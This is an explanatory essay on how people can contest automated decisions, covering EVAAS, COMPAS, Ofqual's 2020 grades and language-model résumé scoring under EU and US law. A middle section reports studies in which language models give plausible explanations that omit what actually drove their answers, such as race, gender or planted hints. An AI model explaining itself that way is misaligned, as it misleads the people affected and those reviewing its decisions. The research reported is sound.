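Horizon's defendants had to prove that a figure was wrong, but teachers in Houston, Texas, couldn't work out how to check their scores. The school district rated them partly with EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that estimated how much a teacher had added to pupils' test results. A teacher could lose her job over a low score. SAS treated the formula and computer code as trade secrets, and the district didn't check the scores itself.

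The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge ruled on several of its claims in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. The only claim he allowed to go to trial was that the district had denied teachers a fair procedure by giving them no meaningful way to verify their scores. He rejected the argument that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching for the district to use at all. The ruling did not settle how accurate the scores were. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

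Publishing the secret formula that made this case famous would have solved only part of the problem. The district had told teachers that it couldn't correct an individual score after the analysis was complete, because changing one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change other teachers' scores. A teacher who found an obvious mistake, such as pupils assigned to the wrong class, would still have had no way to get a new score.

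The judge also suggested that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with fair procedure, a court can overturn the agency's policy without forcing a company to reveal its trade secrets. His ruling gives little sign that he trusted the scores more because they came from a computer. He noted that people make algorithms, and that data-entry mistakes or faults in the code could make a score wrong. The main obstacles to contesting the scores were trade secrecy and the lack of a procedure for correcting them. The teachers also had a union to bring the case, which most rejected job applicants lack.

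### Loomis and the risk score

Eric Loomis had less success contesting his COMPAS reoffending score. In 2013 he pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a car used in a shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when refusing Loomis probation and sending him to prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the company that made COMPAS would not reveal how it weighed the answers.

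The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's appeal against the use of a COMPAS risk score in his sentencing (*State v. Loomis*, 2016). It noted that he could check the questions and answers that went into the score, many of which came from his own statements or public records. He could therefore find out if COMPAS had recorded too many previous arrests, but not if it gave arrests too much weight, because he could see only the answers and the result.

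Checking the answers used to calculate a score doesn't show how much each one affected it. Loomis objected that COMPAS took into account that he was a man. The court accepted that men and women reoffend at different rates, so including gender could make the score more accurate. But Loomis and the state disagreed about how the program used gender, and they couldn't settle the point because the method was secret. Although Loomis knew that his gender was recorded correctly, he didn't know how much it had affected his score.

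The court ruled that judges must not use a risk score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings to judges, including that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rated minority defendants as high risk. A judge who reads this learns that the score may be biased but not by how much, which makes it hard to correct for the bias.

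Secrecy stopped Loomis from testing the formula, but the sentencing judge's later statement that he would have given the same sentence without the score may have mattered more to the result. If the judge was right, a faulty formula made no difference to the sentence. If he was mistaken about his own reasoning, Loomis had no practical way to prove it. Similarly, a recruiter who receives a low score could say that she would have rejected Maria anyway. Having a human make the final decision can make the score harder to contest, because the human can always say that it didn't matter.

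### Four days in August 2020

In 2020, English school-leavers got their computed grades overturned in less than a week. The pandemic had forced the government to cancel exams, so schools gave each pupil a grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, then used a statistical model to stop grades from rising too much. For large classes, the model set how many pupils at a school could get each grade, based mostly on the school's results in previous years, and assigned the grades by rank. A brilliant pupil could miss the top grade if nobody at her school had recently got it, whatever grade her teachers had given her. For very small classes, which were more common at private schools, Ofqual used the teachers' grades.

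Pupils got their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades. After protests by pupils, parents and schools, Ofqual and the government announced on 17 August that pupils would receive their teachers' grade unless the model's was higher.

Ofqual published a long technical account of its model on results day, so secrecy can't have been the main obstacle. But the official appeals process mostly let schools challenge mistakes in the data or procedure, which was no use to a pupil whose data was correct but whose school had a poor record. The pupils won through politics, and several things made this easier than it would be for Maria. They all knew a model had set their grades, received those grades on the same morning, and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. Ministers could also switch to the teachers' grades immediately, and Scotland's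 government had already reversed a similar decision that week.

This is strong evidence that people don't always accept a result just because a computer produced it, but weaker evidence that public protest leads to fairer results. Teachers' grades were much more generous than exam results in earlier years, so the reversal made comparisons with pupils from other years less fair. The protest also depended on many people noticing the same problem at once. A hiring program may affect just as many people, but they apply at different times and seldom meet.

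### What changes with language models

Most of these obstacles could also affect someone whose résumé a language model has scored. The developer may keep the model's weights secret, the company that scores résumés for the employer may keep its prompt secret, and the employer may have no procedure for correcting a score. Each of the three can also refer a complaint to another.

Technical opacity is a larger obstacle with large language models than it was in the four cases. SAS and the makers of COMPAS could have explained their formulas, but publishing every weight of a language model wouldn't give an applicant a reason for the decision that she could understand. Researchers can find some of what happens inside these models, as Karvonen and Marks did when they identified directions for race and gender in the models' activations, but an applicant doesn't have the expertise or access to do this.

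A language model can offer an explanation for any result, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In another test, models gave answers that fitted social stereotypes and justified them with other details in the text.

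Models that reason before they answer can also leave out what influenced their answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, added hints about the answer to its questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The questions were not about hiring, and both models are now old. But in the study by Karvonen and Marks, Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations of its hiring decisions also left out the effect of race and gender.

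An explanation that leaves out a real reason for a decision could make the decision harder to contest than no explanation. Suppose a model marks Maria down partly because she is a woman, but gives her lack of experience with budgets as the reason. She may spend her appeal proving that she has managed budgets. The employer can then ask the model again and get a different reason, such as too little experience with large teams. Human recruiters can mislead her in the same way. The explanation is still useful when it contains a factual mistake that she can correct.

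Repeating a matched-pair test many times would be a better check than asking for reasons. Such a test is easier to run on a language model than it was on EVAAS, because an outsider can often pay to use the same model. But she would also need the employer's prompt, because any bias may depend on it. The model may give different answers to the same request, and its developer may have replaced it by the time she complains. If the employer hasn't saved the prompt, the model's version and the original output, nobody may be able to reconstruct the decision.

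The presumption that exposed the subpostmasters is also poorly suited to language models. Courts ask whether a computer was operating properly, but a model that invents a fact in a witness statement may be working as its developer built it to, by producing likely words. Showing that it had not malfunctioned would not show that the statement was true. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, told the Ministry of Justice that section 69 and the presumption were outdated for systems whose outputs are probabilities. The group's examples of software already in use included generative AI that writes witness statements and crime reports.

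Federal courts in the United States have considered a different approach. Mondaq's *AI in the Courtroom* describes a proposed Rule 707, open for public comment until February 2026, meant to keep AI-generated evidence from bypassing existing reliability standards. A party that offered such evidence without an expert witness would have to show that it met the standard for expert testimony, including reliable methods and enough data. This would put the burden on the party more likely to have access to the system. The rule could help Maria only if her complaint reached a court, and she would still have to learn that a machine had rejected her.

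## Which legal rights help a person challenge an automated decision?

Rejected applicants are more likely to get a reason under EU law, while US law gives them a better chance of joining together to prove a pattern. Neither ensures that they find out when software has marked them down.

Suppose Amina applies for a job as an accountant. A language model scores her résumé at 68 out of 100, and the employer automatically rejects everyone below 70. The same résumé would have scored 71 with a more common local name. To challenge the rejection, Amina has to find out that a model scored her and get a reason she can use. If the employer denies that her name mattered, she may also have to show that the model gives lower scores to other people with similar names.

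### Decisions based "solely" on software

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the article as a ban in principle, so a person doesn't have to object first, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

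Mondaq lists three exceptions to the ban. A company may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. It must also tell people about such decisions when it collects their data. Amina might therefore learn about the model by reading the employer's privacy notice.

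Because of the word "solely", an employer could avoid the rule by having a recruiter click "approve" on every rejection and then saying that a human had decided. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people usually followed biased recommendations, so the recruiter's involvement might change very little.

The CJEU made it harder for companies that produce scores to avoid the rules on automated decisions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. An applicant who was refused a loan after getting a poor score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its general method but kept the weights secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate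 Across Sectors*, a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". Without this ruling, applicants might get no explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores résumés for employers. Amina's case is fairly easy because nobody reads a résumé that scores below 70. The case would be harder if a recruiter read every résumé and overruled the model one time in five, because the Court didn't say how often a human has to disagree before the score no longer counts as the decision.

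### Explanations and trade secrets

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her a poor credit risk.

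The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, in a form she can understand. A formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

The ideal explanation for Amina would be "with a different name, you would have scored 71", which would be a matched-pair test on her own résumé. The company would probably rather tell her that two more years of experience would have raised her score to 74, which could be equally true. The Court didn't say whether a person can choose which change the company has to test. A chatbot's scores can also vary at random, so a three-point difference would mean little unless the company ran the comparison many times.

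The company can't withhold information just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. Eric Loomis had no such procedure when he tried to find out how COMPAS had used his gender.

None of this lets Amina see other applicants' scores. EU discrimination law helps a little. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. In the 2012 *Meister* case, the CJEU held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else, but that a court may count an employer's refusal to give any information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination.

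### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that the GDPR can miss. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, the person affected can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so the right would still apply if a recruiter approved the system's recommendation. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so a fully automated rejection would usually fall under the GDPR instead.

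The EU's summer 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), leave it unclear whether Amina can use Article 86 yet. They didn't change the article, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But for systems listed in Annex III, they postponed the rules for high-risk classification from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. An employer could argue that no hiring tool is legally "high-risk" until then. Amina could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already lists hiring.

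The delay also covers an employer's duty under the Act to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them. Amina may therefore not know that a model was used, even if she already has a right to ask about it.

If a hiring tool is already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. (Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply whether or not the design changes.) Developers update language models often, so this exemption could be short, but an employer might argue that replacing the model inside a hiring tool doesn't significantly change the tool's design.

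### Treatment and impact in US law

US employment law calls direct discrimination "disparate treatment", which means treating someone worse because of race, sex or a similar characteristic. It calls indirect discrimination "disparate impact", which means screening out one group more than another with a rule that looks neutral, such as Duke Power's diploma requirement.

A disparate impact case under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, has up to three stages. The applicant first identifies the practice and shows that it produces a gap in results between groups. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well with less unequal results.

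Marking Amina down for her name sounds like disparate treatment. But she would have to prove that she was rejected because of her ethnicity, and an employer that didn't know how names affected the model's output would deny that motive. A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of motive, but it does require figures for many applicants. The same law protects men and white applicants, which matters because many recent chatbots slightly favour women and Black applicants. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof.

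Federal agencies have largely stopped helping with impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give such cases low priority. That September, the Associated Press reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, would close its pending impact complaints. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the EEOC had earlier supported a major lawsuit over hiring software, citing AI guidance that it later deleted.

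A president can't repeal the disparate-impact rule, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Applicants can still sue, but they have lost the free help of an agency that could demand an employer's records, which Amina needs more than anything else.

### Mobley v. Workday

The lawsuit the EEOC supported is the leading US test of these rules. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and got no offers, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no recruiter had read his application.

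Mobley sued Workday, the software supplier, instead of the employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. She let the disparate impact claims continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If courts ultimately accept that theory, applicants could challenge a widely used program in one case, without suing hundreds of companies.

In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people have to opt into (Holland & Knight, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. The plaintiffs have since also asked for class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. Amina's complaint is about her name, so she couldn't join the age claim, but a class action about race might include her.

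On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the class actions and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions and that no evidence shows its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' statements describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it.

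The comparison between employers is a fair point, since most applicants get rejected with or without biased software, but it doesn't show that the software is unbiased. The missing age data is a more general problem, because a company that never records applicants' ages leaves little evidence of how it treats older ones.

The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. The age claim also has a legal weakness because two appeals courts have held in other cases that federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring impact claims, as HR Dive notes. Workday makes the same argument, but Judge Lin rejected it and refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. The race and sex claims rest on Title VII, which clearly covers applicants.

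### State and city rules

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The original would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops this duty and the annual impact assessments. The new law gives individuals a right to notice, an explanation, correction of wrong data and human review, and requires companies to keep records for three years, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*.

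The new rules start on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays them. They cover software that "materially influences" a decision, so an employer can't avoid them just by having a human approve the result. But the right to correct data wouldn't help Amina, because the employer already has her correct name. She also couldn't sue under this law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Penalties are up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

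Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have explicitly applied the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools. Employers must keep the related data for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias. From January 2027, the state's privacy regulations will require larger businesses to notify people before using certain software for important decisions, and to explain its results on request. These privacy rules apply only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so a business could argue that a person was involved enough to exempt it, as it could under the GDPR's "solely".

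Connecticut took a simpler approach. Since October 2026, employers there haven't been able to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Amina would still have to prove her claim.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year. Employers must also publish selection rates by sex and race, and notify applicants in advance. Fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation.

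Few employers seem to comply, though it's hard to be sure. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and employers decide whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may consider itself exempt or may not use such a tool.

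The city has done little to check whether companies comply with this law. A state comptroller's audit published in December 2025 found that the responsible agency had received only two complaints in about two years. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Waiting for complaints is a poor way to enforce this law, because an applicant who never gets a notice has no reason to complain.

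### One applicant or thousands

The table shows how far each route would get Amina if she lived where it applied.

| Route | Would she learn about the model? | Would she get a usable reason? | Could she prove a pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Perhaps, from a privacy notice | Perhaps, if the company tests the effect of her name | Not from her own data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not reliably before December 2027 | Perhaps, but it may not mention her name | No |
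| US impact lawsuit | Not before suing | Only through evidence the employer has to hand over | Yes, with enough applicants and data on race |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Yes, from a notice | Perhaps | No |
| New York City | Yes, if the employer complies | No | Only if the bias shows up in overall selection rates |

Like Maria, Amina could catch a factual mistake on her own but not a small bias, which shows up only across many decisions. With hiring records alone, a group of plaintiffs would need results for about 2,800 applicants of each race with similar qualifications to have an 80% chance of detecting the 2.1-point racial gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the same chance, an auditor who could run the model would need only about 1,000 résumés, each tried once with a white-sounding name and once with a Black-sounding one.

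New York's law requires a comparison of groups' selection rates, not that kind of test. Because GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 91% of all applicants, its gap would give a ratio of about 0.98, far above the four-fifths guideline. The published audit would look reassuring even though the model had treated identical résumés differently.

An auditor who tests for racial bias among real applicants needs to know their race, which EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive data. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act let more companies use such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but they don't require anyone to look for bias, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out. A matched-pair test largely avoids the need for such data because the auditor chooses the names.

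In a group action, a court can order compensation, but these cases are slow. By the March hearing, Mobley's case will have lasted four years without a ruling on whether the software is biased.

### Do explanations and appeals seem fairer?

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues showed 267 people an automated loan decision and varied whether it came with each of three common safeguards: an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made people rate the information they received as fairer, and being able to contest the decision made them rate the procedure as fairer. Both ratings were linked to how fair people found the decision overall. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

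That raises doubts about laws that rely mainly on human involvement to protect people, though the participants in the study weren't really applying for a loan. In their comments, they wanted enough information to understand the decision but not too much, and they wanted consistent rules that still took account of their own circumstances.

The kind of human involvement may matter more than its presence. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked people how they would want an algorithm's decision reviewed. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. A recruiter who silently approves a list of scores provides a human reviewer and perhaps a quick answer, but no chance to take part.

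An explanation may leave out the real reason for a decision, which can make the decision seem fairer than it is to reviewers as well as applicants. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl had people guess someone's occupation from a short biography, with a recommendation from an AI. When explanations highlighted words that were obviously linked to gender and irrelevant to the job, people overruled stereotyped recommendations. When the highlighted words seemed relevant to the job, people tended to accept stereotyped mistakes. The explanations didn't help them tell good recommendations from bad ones. A recruiter reviewing Amina's score might therefore notice bias if the explanation mentioned her name, but a plausible comment about her experience could make him more confident in the score.

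### Too expensive or too weak?

Businesses complain that these duties cost too much for what they achieve. Byte Back (2026) reports that critics of Colorado's original law objected to its broad scope, its burden on companies and uncertainty about how to comply. EU legislators gave similar reasons for their delay, saying that late technical standards and many unprepared national authorities had made compliance more expensive than expected.

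The complaint about uncertainty is reasonable, because a company can't easily meet an unfinished standard. But that is a reason to finish the standards. The EU responded by keeping its duties and postponing them, while Colorado dropped its duty to prevent discrimination and kept individuals' rights, which are weakest against the kind of bias Amina faces.

In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European consumer organisation, warns that Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation" without clear guidelines. It wants companies to give explanations without waiting for a request, justify any refusal, and include enough detail for a person to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. Somebody must also handle those complaints, but when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its timeline in 2026, only five EU countries had fully notified their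 contact points for enforcing the AI Act, and three more had done so provisionally.

BEUC's proposal would help Amina learn about the model, but even a detailed explanation from an employer that has never tested for name bias couldn't tell her whether the model has it. A matched-pair test on 1,000 résumés is cheap for any company that can already run the model on thousands of applications. Keeping the records an investigator would need to repeat the test on Amina's own résumé costs even less.
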